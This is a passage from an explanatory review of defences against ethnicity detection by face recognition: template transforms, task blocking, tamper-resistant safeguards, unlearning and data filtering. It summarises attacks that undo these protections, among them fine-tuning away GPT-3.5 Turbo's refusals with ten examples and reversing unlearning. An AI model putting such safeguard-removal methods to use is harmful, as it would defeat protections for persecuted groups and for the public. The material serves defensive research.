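1. The transform is a linear map. It multiplies the embedding's 512 numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and scales the resulting shorter list to length one. The list might have 22 numbers or 128.
2. The map starts from the leading principal components of 500,000 training images. It can therefore recognise people reasonably well before training begins.
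3. An opposing classifier, part of it a neural network, learns to predict the group from the template. The map then changes to raise the entropy of the classifier's answer, which means pushing it towards equal odds on every group.
4. For any two photographs of the same person, the map pays a penalty of (r₁·r₂ − x₁·x₂)². Here x₁ and x₂ are the original embeddings, r₁ and r₂ the new templates, and the dot product measures similarity. The penalty keeps the pair about as similar as before. Without it, the map could satisfy step 3 by giving everybody the same template.

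During training, a decoder also learns to rebuild the original embedding from the template and a small separate code for the trait. The decoder and a memory of earlier templates made little difference. The penalty in step 4 had a large effect, raising the true match rate from 41.0% to 83.9% in one test on ethnicity.

The table gives the main results for ethnicity. The match rates and the ethnicity scores come from different photo collections.

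| Stored template | True match rate | Leakage, classifiers trained on other data | Leakage, classifiers trained on the same collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original embedding | 97.6% | 90.0% | 94.8% |
| After LEACE | 97.6% | 89.5% | not tested |
| 22 principal components | 82.2% | 35.1% | 35.4% |
| TEMPER, 22 numbers | 79.6% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| TEMPER, 128 numbers | 95.0% | 36.2% | 53.4% |

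When leakage is measured with classifiers trained on other data, TEMPER is clearly the best method available. Öztürk and colleagues count leakage of up to 27.5% as near chance, and at that level TEMPER keeps a true match rate of 79.6%. One earlier method, which only shuffles blocks of the template, never got leakage below 28.6%, and none of the others kept a match rate above 20.8%. Most of TEMPER's reduction in leakage comes from shortening the template. Keeping 22 principal components cuts ethnicity leakage from 90.0% to 35.1%, and training against the classifier removes about nine more points.

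Removing ethnic information makes recognition much less accurate, which is a serious drawback in any system people depend on. One system went from failing to recognise one genuine user in 42 to failing to recognise one in five. In a harder test on single photographs, the true match rate fell from 96.8% to 25.9%, though that figure is noisy because only 12 comparisons set the threshold.

### What better classifiers recover

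The last column of the table is more worrying. For these tests, Öztürk and colleagues split the test collection in half by person, trained classifiers on one half and tried them on the other. Each classifier trained on at most 19,000 templates instead of 3.1 million, but the templates came from the same collection as the targets. Scores rose above the near-chance threshold for every ethnicity setting of TEMPER they tried. For the setting that had looked like the best compromise, the score rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, more than twice that of random guessing.

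Someone who steals a company's template file could well find the ethnicity of a few thousand of the people in it from names or public profiles. They could then use those people's templates to train a model that predicts the ethnicity of everyone else in the file.

A leakage of 30.0% is still weak, and a classifier that used it to label individuals would be wrong most of the time. But it might show which of several buildings has the most members of a group, much as St Petersburg's cameras can for districts.

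TEMPER also hides only the categories it was trained to hide. Öztürk and colleagues assigned the ethnic labels in their training data themselves, and in one test collection they counted Middle Eastern and Hispanic people as Caucasian. Their tests don't show how well TEMPER would hide the difference between Uyghur and Han faces. To train it to do so, a defender would need a large set of faces labelled Uyghur and Han, which is also what somebody building a detector needs. Shortening the template requires no labels, so it would probably give some protection to groups missing from the training labels.

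TEMPER might also make a list of some members of a group less useful for detecting the rest, because with 128 numbers it spread false matches more evenly across groups. The Gini index of the groups' false match rates, which is 0 when they are all equal, fell from 0.30 to 0.12. But this helps only if the police force running the list uses TEMPER.

### Reading race from "protected" pictures

Some systems scramble a photograph on the user's phone before sending it, so that a bank, for example, can match the face but supposedly can't reconstruct it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three such schemes, MinusFace, PartialFace and DecoyFace, in *FaceLinkGen*. They trained a face recognition network to produce the same embedding from the scrambled version as from the original photograph, then used a generator to draw a new face from that embedding. Amazon's face verification service accepted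 between 74.9% and 99.6% of these faces as the original person, depending on the scheme.

They also added a small classifier to read race directly from the protected version, using FairFace's seven categories.

| Input | Race correct |
| --- | --- |
| Original photographs | 71.3% |
| PartialFace | 68.6% |
| MinusFace | 65.0% |
| DecoyFace | 62.2% |

Protection reduced the classifier's performance by 3 to 9 percentage points. These schemes are meant to hide what a person looks like and are not specifically claimed to hide race, so this failure is different from that of SensitiveNets. It is arguably worse, since anyone who can see a face can usually guess at ethnicity. DecoyFace has no public code, so the team tested its own reconstruction and confirmed that its key measures were close to the published ones.

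In their original tests, MinusFace and PartialFace prevented a network from rebuilding the photograph. Guo and colleagues later got nearly perfect reconstructions with much the same kind of network by changing how they trained it. Soft-biometric protection had also looked strong until somebody trained a better classifier. *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection* (2023) reports that it is feasible to rebuild faces from embeddings transformed to hide traits, depending on how complex the transform is.

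Guo and colleagues suggest using secret keys or encryption instead. With homomorphic encryption, a server can compare two encrypted templates without decrypting them, so a thief who steals the file without the key gets nothing useful. This avoids the trade-off between recognizing faces and hiding ethnicity, because the template keeps all its information and only the key holder can use it. They cite a processing time of 2.83 milliseconds per pair of faces. That is negligible when someone logs in to a bank, but comparing one face with 12 million others, one after another, would take more than nine hours. This delay would be a serious drawback for a police database, but it could be a reason to choose encryption for a company that worries about what police might do with its data.

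### Who is protected

Removing ethnic information from face templates helps protect people when somebody steals the file, or one organisation passes it to another, and the recipient has little other information about them. This is often true of criminals and data brokers. The operator must also have deleted the photographs and original embeddings, since either could reveal ethnicity. No change to the templates would have helped the Rohingya, because a person's presence in the register already showed their ethnicity.

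Other columns in the file can also reveal who belongs to a group, and no transform of the face data can prevent that. He et al. give a formula for how much a yes-or-no entry reveals by itself. If one member of the group and one non-member are picked at random, the entry identifies the member with probability ½ + |β|/2, counting ties as half, where β is the share of members with the entry minus the share of non-members with it. If 80% of a group and 10% of everybody else live in a certain district, β is 0.7 and the address alone identifies the member 85% of the time.

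A government with its own identity photographs can get round the protection by using the templates to recognise people. If it has the network and the transform, it can run its photographs through them, match the results against the file of templates, and look up each person's ethnicity in its own records. Öztürk and colleagues leave this case out of their threat model, noting that such an attacker would succeed as often as the system recognises people. More accurate recognition therefore makes the protection weaker against this attack. If the file contains names, the government can look people up without matching faces.

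Removing ethnic information is easiest to bypass for an operator that wants to classify people by ethnicity. Such an operator can skip the transform, or run the original network again on its photographs and train a classifier on the output. Police forces that bought Uyghur detectors were working from camera images, so a rule about what their stored templates contained would not have affected the detectors.

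## Training a model to resist adaptation to a forbidden task

An operator can skip a transform that hides ethnicity. Some researchers have tried to change the network so that it keeps doing its ordinary job but gives poor results to anyone who fine-tunes it for a forbidden task. Henderson and colleagues called this task blocking. They listed race detection and the identification of dissidents among the uses a developer might want to block, and proposed task blocking as a supplement to licences and access rules, which do little once the weights leak.

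The developer searches for starting weights that make later training on the forbidden task work poorly. "Self-Destructing Models: Increasing the Costs of Harmful Dual Uses of Foundation Models" calls the result a "self-destructing model", although nothing in it is destroyed.

Ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, does not make it resist adaptation to a forbidden task. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes a test in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of 20 cents. OpenAI hosted the model but let customers fine-tune it. A hosted model that strangers can fine-tune therefore carries some of the risk of a released one.

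### What counts as a successful block

A block works if the released model gives an adapter no head start. Henderson and colleagues measure the head start against a randomly initialised model, a network of the same design whose weights are still random numbers because nobody has trained it. For an adapter with n labelled examples,

gain(n) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

where θ stands for the released weights, θʳ for the random ones, Dₙ for the n examples, f for a way of adapting the model and M for the score on the forbidden task. Each maximum is the best score an adapter can get from all the ways of adapting that they can afford to try. The block succeeds if the gain, averaged over several values of n, is zero or less.

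Suppose that, with 100 labelled faces, someone gets 85% accuracy by adapting the released model and 60% by training from random weights. The released model gives them a gain of 25 points. If the developer's training against adaptation lowers the 85% to 59%, the gain becomes −1 point, and the released model is no better a starting point than random weights.

Someone with plenty of labelled examples could train a model from random weights to do the task, so the benefit of a pretrained model to them is the computing time it saves. Henderson and colleagues define a second gain as the computing time needed to reach a given score from random weights minus the time needed from the released weights. They tested only the gain for a fixed amount of data.

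### The MLAC algorithm

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) is a method for training a model to resist adaptation to a forbidden task. The maker needs a pretrained model, data for the wanted task and data for the forbidden one.

1. The maker adds an output layer for the forbidden task and sets a learning rate, the size of each training step. Both belong to a simulated adapter.
2. The maker picks a way of fine-tuning at random from a prepared set.
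3. The maker draws one batch of examples of the wanted task, K batches of the forbidden task, and a further forbidden batch to hold back for testing.
4. In the inner loop, a copy of the model trains on the K forbidden batches, one step per batch. The maker keeps the version that exists after each step.
5. The maker measures the loss of all K versions on the held-back batch. The loss is a number that rises as predictions get worse.
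6. The maker also measures the loss of the original, unadapted model on the wanted task.
7. In the outer loop, the maker changes the original model's weights θ by θ ← θ − η∇(ℓ_wanted − average of the K forbidden losses), where η is a step size and ∇ gives the direction in which the bracket rises fastest. This lowers the loss on the wanted task and raises the loss that an adapter would have *after* training.
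8. The maker adjusts the simulated adapter's output layer and learning rate in the opposite direction, to lower the forbidden loss, so that the model always trains against a competent opponent.
9. The maker improves the output layer for the wanted task and goes back to step 2.

Step 7 separates MLAC from simpler methods. Two sets of weights might both do no better than guessing at the forbidden task, yet five steps of fine-tuning could take one to 80% accuracy and the other to only 52%. A method based only on current performance would treat the two alike, while MLAC moves the model towards the second.

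The algorithm also needs a correction for tasks with two possible answers. The easiest way to get a very high loss is to be wrong every time, but anyone can get the right answers from a model that is always wrong about gender by reversing its output. Henderson and colleagues therefore rescale each adapted version's output as favourably as possible before they measure the loss on the forbidden task, so that reversing the answers does not raise the loss.

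### The experiment on biographies

The researchers tested the method on a public collection of professional biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. Predicting profession was the desired task and predicting gender was the forbidden one. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because a randomly initialized model could otherwise learn to classify gender with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples. Pretraining could hardly improve on that, so the method would have had almost no advantage to block.

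Henderson and colleagues trained BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's language model BERT, with MLAC for 50,000 steps. They then took the role of the adapter and ran 50 fine-tuning trials to find the best settings. They repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and different samples of data. They could choose settings using the full evaluation set, which a real adapter would not have, so the test favoured the adapter.

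At every amount of data tested, the blocked model predicted gender about as well as a model that started from random weights, which still learns something from the examples. Sixteen simulated steps in the inner loop were enough, although the adapter trained for up to 1,000. The blocked model kept its ability to predict professions.

Adversarial censoring, the simpler method they compared with MLAC, had no visible effect on what an adapter could achieve. It trains the model against an opposing classifier without simulating fine-tuning, which is equivalent to MLAC with K set to zero and no rescaling. The result fits what Öztürk and colleagues found with face templates, where a new classifier recovered gender after the one used in training had failed.

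This demonstration covers only one pair of tasks and one tiny model. The maker trained the model directly on the wanted task, so the result does not show that users could still fine-tune it for other harmless purposes. Henderson and colleagues list larger models, stronger adapters and related but different datasets as future work, and warn that a maker may trust the block too much.

### Non-transferable learning and SOPHON

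Task blocking had a forerunner with a commercial aim. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted to protect a company's model as intellectual property by making it work only on approved data. Their example is a recommendation system that a company trains on adults and wants to keep from working on teenagers. The training objective is

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis)

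L_S is the loss on the approved data and L_A the loss on the data to block. L_dis measures how far apart the network places the two kinds of data internally. Minimising L keeps the model accurate on the approved data, makes it inaccurate on the blocked data, and increases the distance between the two. The constants α and β stop the second term from dominating the first. If the maker does not know which data to block, a generator network produces variations on the approved data to serve as the blocked set.

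This objective does not simulate fine-tuning. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *SOPHON* how much that matters. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object in one image dataset, ImageNette, and tried to stop anyone from adapting it to another, CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 also has ten categories, so guessing scores 10%.

| Starting point | Accuracy on the wanted pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning the whole network |
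| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | – | 62.7% |
| Unprotected model | 99.6% | 84.8–85.1% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4–86.7% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 13.3–15.2% |

Non-transferable learning kept the model at about 10% on CIFAR-10 until somebody fine-tuned it, and then gave no protection at all.

SOPHON, like MLAC, simulates an adapter's training and then changes the starting weights so that this training works poorly. It simulates 50 steps at a time. Its main technical addition is a better loss for making a model perform badly on a task. The usual loss for classifiers is −log ŷ, where ŷ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Its gradient grows as the answers get worse, so training to raise this loss speeds up as it succeeds and often diverges. Deng and colleagues instead minimise −log(1 − ŷ), whose gradient shrinks to zero as ŷ does, so training stabilises.

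They illustrate this choice with racial profiling. Given face photographs with race labels, the new loss suppresses race classification and can leave other abilities, such as gender classification, intact. An alternative loss trains the model to assign equal probability to every answer. It needs no labels, but it suppresses all face classification. They did not test this example. Their classifiers were tested on objects and digits, and faces appeared only in a test of whether an image generator could learn to produce them.

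The 13% to 15% in the table also depends on how the adapter trains. Under some common settings accuracy was still rising when the test ended, so Deng and colleagues trained for 30 more passes through the data. Two settings then reached 78.8% and 75.6%, and a third averaged 49.8% with very large variation between runs. Deng and colleagues report an improvement of 10.1 to 13.4 points over training from scratch, for about ten times the effort. Because the gain is positive, the block has failed by Henderson and colleagues' measure for a fixed amount of data. The adapter still needs more computing time, but somebody with few labelled pictures and a spare machine would accept that.

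### An independent test

*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) compares five published methods, including SOPHON and the original non-transferable learning, under the same conditions. It reports attacks on two collections of small pictures of animals and vehicles, in which the attacker had a tenth of the training data. The table shows the highest accuracy that any of the paper's fine-tuning attacks reached on the blocked pictures.

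| Method | Wanted pictures, before attack | Blocked pictures, before attack | Blocked pictures, attacker has labelled examples of them | Blocked pictures, attacker has only wanted examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 88.2% | 65.7% | – | – |
| Non-transferable learning | 83.9% | 9.9% | 37.8% | 44.3% |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1% | 10.7% | 15.9% | 61.0% |
| H-NTL | 87.2% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
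| CUPI-domain | 86.0% | 11.3% | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| SOPHON | 69.5% | 24.8% | 72.9% | 60.1% |

SOPHON was the only one of the five methods designed to resist fine-tuning on the forbidden data, but it resisted that fine-tuning the least. It also reduced accuracy on the permitted images the most, by nearly 19 points. Its settings may not have suited the older, simpler network that Hong and colleagues used, or the two datasets may have been too similar to separate cleanly.

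The results in the last column are at least as discouraging. An attacker with no examples of the blocked pictures brought four of the five methods to within six points of ordinary training, so a maker cannot count on the forbidden data being scarce.

Even without an attack, blocking reduced accuracy on the images the model was meant to classify, and the loss was larger on more varied datasets. On one dataset with many categories and drawing styles, accuracy on those images was 45.6% after ordinary training and 7.6% after non-transferable learning. Hong and colleagues conclude that none of the methods fully resists fine-tuning on blocked data. They did not report the accuracy an attacker would get by training from random weights, so their figures do not show how often that would have been a better choice than fine-tuning.

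### Language models and image generators

Large language models brought more attention to the problem. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that aims to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. The paper covers safeguards that withhold knowledge useful for weapons and safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, and it reports that TAR was the first method to withstand the paper's extensive attacks. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, extended SOPHON's approach to text-to-image models. Their protection lasted through 500 steps of malicious fine-tuning, while two earlier defences failed after about two and ten steps. That is a large improvement, but 500 steps is a small budget, since Deng and colleagues had tested their much smaller classifiers for 5,000.

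Later work on language models has been less encouraging. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised the success rate of harmful requests to safeguarded open models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without fine-tuning. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) says that there are few ways to defend a model whose weights are public and many ways to compromise it.

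Training a model to resist adaptation does not help if the model can already do the forbidden task. A general vision-language model that labels faces by race on request needs no adaptation. Its maker would have to remove the ability, by unlearning or by leaving data out of training, before resistance to adaptation could help.

### Two methods from 2026

Private-mask pretraining does not require the maker to name a forbidden task. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) start with 500 warm-up steps and identify the 70% of weights that receive the strongest training signals. For the rest of pretraining they update only those weights and leave the other 30% at their random starting values. They then publish all the weights but keep the list of trained ones, the mask, private. Anyone who fine-tunes the model without the mask also changes the untrained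 weights, which makes the fine-tuning less effective. A trusted user who gets the mask can use it to update only the trained weights.

The method has a real but modest effect. After fine-tuning, a model of about 1.1 billion weights scored 83.1% without the method and 76.0% with it on a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, and 79.4% and 63.8% on a test of whether a passage answers a question. Both versions had scored about 50% on these tests before fine-tuning, which is chance, so the protected one still gained 25 and 13 points. Those starting scores also weaken the claim that the method preserves the model's ordinary ability, because equal scores at chance don't show that the two versions have equal ability.

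The supporting proof has a similar gap. It shows that, under certain assumptions, a small step of fine-tuning without the mask tends to damage performance on the *original* training data, which does not matter to someone who wants a classifier of dissidents. The method also hinders everyone else who adapts the model, including hospitals and schools, and the freedom to adapt a model is much of the reason for releasing it.

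*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to let a model learn from harmless examples but not from harmful ones. During training, a signal called the gradient passes backwards through the network and determines how each weight changes. The method adds a layer near the model's output that cuts off this signal when a training example looks harmful.

To decide which examples look harmful, the maker runs a set of known ones through the model and records the list of numbers, h, that each produces at that layer. The maker then finds the directions in which these lists have no component, called their null space, and builds a matrix W that keeps only those directions. For a new example the layer computes

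r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

which is the share of h's length that lies outside the harmful pattern. If r is at or below a threshold, the layer passes no gradient back. With two numbers in place of thousands, suppose that all the known harmful examples lie along the horizontal axis, like (3, 0) and (5, 0). W keeps the vertical part, so r is 0 for each of them. A harmless example at (3, 4) has a vertical part of 4 and a length of 5, which gives r = 0.8, and training on it goes ahead. A further calculation undoes the layer's effect on the model's answers, so that users notice no difference.

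Huang and colleagues tested this on two language models of 8 and 14 billion weights with three sets of harmful questions. After harmful fine-tuning, the protected models answered 1% to 7% of the harmful questions, the same as before, while unprotected models answered up to 78%. On the two easier sets, the layer let every harmless example through. On the hardest set, it let through 79% for one model and 69% for the other, so it would have blocked a fifth to a third of users' legitimate training data.

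Two conditions made this test easier for the defender. The attack used harmful examples that the maker already held, and the attacker was not allowed to remove, bypass or retrain the protective layer. Huang and colleagues argue that a maker could fuse the layer with its neighbours, but they did not test a fused version against an attacker. The exact form of the method also works for only tens of harmful examples, because a larger set soon fills every direction. A looser form handles more, but the gap between harmful and harmless examples shrinks as the set grows.

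### Blocking ethnicity in a face model

None of these experiments blocked ethnicity detection in a face matcher, and there are reasons to expect it to be harder to block than the tasks they blocked.

Resisting adaptation is difficult for face recognition models because the wanted and forbidden tasks use the same photographs. Non-transferable learning separates two kinds of input, but a matcher must recognise the same faces that an ethnicity detector would label. The gate that Huang and colleagues built has the same difficulty. In their tests the text itself was harmful, whereas photographs used to train an ethnicity detector look exactly like those used to train a matcher. Only the labels differ, and the gate does not use them. A maker could set the gate to stop all learning from Uyghur faces, but it would then have to distinguish Uyghur faces from others, and anyone with the model file would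 have a detector.

MLAC and SOPHON's loss for labelled data both use the label, so they are better candidates, but the permitted and forbidden tasks overlap. A model can keep its ability to predict profession and lose much of its ability to predict gender, because profession does not determine gender. Identity does determine ethnicity, which is why hiding ethnicity reduced recognition accuracy so much in TEMPER. Task blocking has a weaker goal than TEMPER, since it only has to make adapting the network no better than training one from scratch, but its opponent can also alter the network. Nobody has measured how much recognition accuracy it would lose.

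The maker also has to name in advance every minority that some government might persecute. Henderson and colleagues assume that the maker knows the harmful use and has data for it, and acknowledge that collecting such data carries its own risks. As with TEMPER, blocking Uyghur detection would take labelled Uyghur and Han faces, since a block trained on broader categories might not carry over to this task.

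A block on ethnicity detection also does nothing about matching faces against a list of one community's members, since that is the wanted task.

### The from-scratch baseline

Even a model that perfectly resists adaptation cannot make someone do worse on the forbidden task than they would without it, because they can discard its weights and train from scratch. If they would score U by adapting an unprotected model and S by training from random weights, the protection can lower their score by at most U − S.

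How much a perfect block could lower an adapter's accuracy depends on the task. In Deng and colleagues' tests on three collections of object pictures, training from scratch reached 62.7%, 51.3% and 46.3%, and fine-tuning an unprotected model reached 84.9%, 74.4% and 71.7%, so a perfect block would have lowered the adapter's accuracy by 22 to 25 points. On two collections of digits, which are much easier, both approaches scored high, so a block could have lowered accuracy only slightly. The biographies with their pronouns left in are an extreme case, since a randomly initialized model already got over 90% from ten examples.

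Ethnicity detection from faces probably lies somewhere in between, depending on who is doing it. Someone with a few hundred labelled photographs gets most of their ability from the pretrained model, so a block could greatly reduce their accuracy. A state that records ethnicity with its identity photographs has millions of labelled faces, and S rises with each one. Extra computing time would not deter it, because a face network can be small enough to run on a phone. A block that lowers such a state's accuracy by 20 points might still leave it with a product it would accept, given the 70% in the Chinese police ministry's draft standard.

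The adapter can also usually start from another open model instead of from nothing. If O is the best score they can get that way, the block lowers their score by only U minus the larger of S and O. Sony and colleagues found 41 publicly available models to test on faces, and a maker who blocks the next version of a model cannot recall copies of the last one. For faces, O is already close to U, so a single maker's block would lower the adapter's score by almost nothing.

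The approach makes more sense where good models are scarce and expensive to train. Commercial language models still handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly, so if the first good open model for either language resisted adaptation, it could deny a real advantage to anyone who wanted to monitor people who speak that language. But the forbidden task would be something like sorting posts by the opinions in them, and a newspaper that wants to know what its readers think needs the same ability.

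## Unlearning and leaving data out of training

The maker of a general vision-language model that sorts faces by race can remove this ability by unlearning, which changes the finished model, or prevent it in a new model by filtering the relevant material out of the training data. Because filtering happens before training, a maker who filters out the wrong material can fix the mistake only by training again, which for a large model costs far more than unlearning.

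### How unlearning works

The maker collects examples of what the model should lose, called the forget set, and examples of what it should keep, called the retain set. Ordinary training lowers the loss. The plainest kind of unlearning minimises

L_retain − λ · L_forget

so that the loss falls on the retain set and rises on the forget set. The constant λ sets how hard the maker pushes. Researchers call the second part gradient ascent. It has no natural stopping point, because a prediction can always get worse, and too much of it damages everything else the model does. In tests on image generators, *UNO* (2025) reports that gradient ascent, with or without a retain set, became unstable and produced white pictures.

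Other methods work on a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each input. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations for the forget set towards a random vector, while keeping those for the retain set close to their original values.

Ideally, unlearning produces a model that behaves as if it had been trained without the data to be forgotten. It can come close to this when forgetting one person. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) made a face recognition network forget one of ten people, and its combined score came within 0.61% of a retrained network's. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) covers a similar task, forgetting one person out of 200. This would help someone who wants a company's model to forget their face. Ethnicity is harder to separate because photographs of the people the model should still recognise also contain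 information about it.

### An image model that should not sort faces

Suppose a company wants its general image model to stop sorting faces by ethnicity but still find faces in pictures and help doctors with photographs of skin.

1. The forget set is face photographs with ethnic labels.
2. The retain set is pictures with boxes drawn around the faces, skin photographs with diagnoses, and a broad sample of everything else.
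3. The company measures the loss on the forget set. With four equally common groups, a model that gives the right group a probability of 80% has a loss of −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Pure guessing gives −ln 0.25, or about 1.39.
4. Training raises the forget loss to 1.39 and stops there because, as with MLAC, a user could reverse answers that are reliably wrong.
5. The company checks the retain set, then fine-tunes a copy on a few hundred labelled faces to see how quickly the ability returns.

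Face detection would probably still work after unlearning, since a program can draw a box around a face without distinguishing one group from another. The ability to diagnose skin conditions is harder to preserve. Inflammation that looks red on pale skin can look purple or brown on dark skin, so an accurate model has to take skin colour into account, and skin colour is also one of the clues to some broad ethnic categories. If the retain set has few photographs of dark skin, unlearning could make diagnosis worse for patients with dark skin while barely changing the average score.

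A company could delete captions that name ethnic groups, so that the model cannot connect a face with the word "Uyghur". But somebody with a few thousand labelled photographs could still train a classifier on the model's embeddings, as they could with FaceNet's. If the company instead deleted the photographs of a group, the model would probably get worse at every task involving those people, including finding their faces and analyzing images of their skin.

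### How long unlearning lasts

Unlearning has held up badly against further training. Casper and colleagues found in a review of the tests that researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists training on thousands of harmful examples or more. When other researchers attacked the defences, even the best withstood only several hundred steps of further training. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), also gives the figure of several hundred steps, but cites Casper and colleagues for it.

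Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, say that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, mention attacks that needed as few as ten examples, all unrelated to the forgotten subject. They conclude that unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it. This would explain why the knowledge comes back so quickly.

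A removed ability can also come back by accident. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) describes image generators that researchers edited to produce fewer unsafe pictures and then fine-tuned. In one test, 12 of the 43 pictures that counted as safe after the edit no longer did after fine-tuning.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned a subject is harder to tamper with. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, 8.42% of those in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier to let harmless documents back in during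 the last stage of training. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers used a public test of biological knowledge on which always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, where the model rated each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

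O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. One earlier safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's processing of the forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

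Even so, the whole attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more, and they suggest that data may be the real obstacle. The dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can also use information that somebody puts in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the question came with a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

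### Suppression during training

Text that the filter lets through may still teach a model some of the subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They found that filtering individual medical tokens did less harm to the model's other abilities than filtering whole documents. Token filtering slowed the learning of medicine more in larger models, and they report a 7,000-fold slowdown for their largest models.

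Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine, and combined filtering with unlearning while the model was still being built.

1. A classifier ranks the training documents by medical content, and the researchers remove the top of the list, up to 20% of the text.
2. The model trains on what is left.
3. After every 50 steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.
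4. The training program normally keeps a running record of past changes to guide the next one. Here it keeps separate records for learning and for suppression.

Step 4 mattered a great deal. With a shared record, suppression looked stronger at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra suppression disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and performance on biology fell much more. A test that stopped before the fine-tuning attack would therefore have favoured the worse method.

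To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Weights in the model | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering documents, with suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
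| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At about 1 billion weights, suppression required over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as filtering alone. RMU after training added very little at any size. The suppressed model's predictions of general text were almost unaffected, but its answers in biology, the subject closest to medicine, got somewhat worse.

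The advantage is large only in relative terms. Two million tokens is roughly the text of fifteen long books, or 0.010% of what the model had trained on, and every method in the table eventually failed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood training on far more text, but the results aren't directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with specialist questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested only whether a model caught up with an unfiltered one, which at this size probably knows little medicine.

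There is little evidence on how well such techniques work in released products, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a key evidence gap. It notes that OpenAI used some of them in its gpt-oss models and reported that maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's thresholds for dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues, however, cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss.

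### Tests on pictures of people

The experiments on filtering and suppression above concern biology and medicine in language models. No published experiment seems to have made a face or image model unlearn ethnicity. In the closest study, *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) tried to make CLIP forget young women. CLIP is an open model from OpenAI that places pictures and captions in the same embedding space, so it can classify a photograph by finding the nearest caption. The researchers gave it four captions, for young women, old women, young men and old men, and tested it on 19,962 photographs of celebrities. The table shows the results for one of the three versions they tried.

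| Method | Young women sorted correctly | Average for the other three groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 98.8% | 54.5% |
| Delete the caption "young woman" | 0% | 78.6% |
| Delete it and blend it into the other captions | 0% | 82.8% |
| Remove the "young woman" direction from the picture embeddings | 64.3% | 33.1% |

After the caption for young women was deleted, CLIP could no longer give that answer, which looks like perfect forgetting. It chose among the three remaining captions instead and tended to call young women old. Accuracy on old women rose by 71 points because CLIP had previously called many of them young. If a company deleted the caption for one ethnic group, the model would probably assign its members to whichever remaining group looked most similar. The deletion also doesn't change how the network processes photographs, so anyone with the weights can add the caption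 back.

Removing a direction from the picture embeddings changes them, but the model forgot only part of the category and became worse at recognising the other groups. Haruna and colleagues attribute this to the average embedding for young women being very close to the average for everyone else, and argue that no linear method could remove the category completely. That seems too strong, because LEACE, a linear method, can equalise group averages however close they are. The more serious obstacle is that neural networks could still predict ethnicity from face templates after LEACE was applied.

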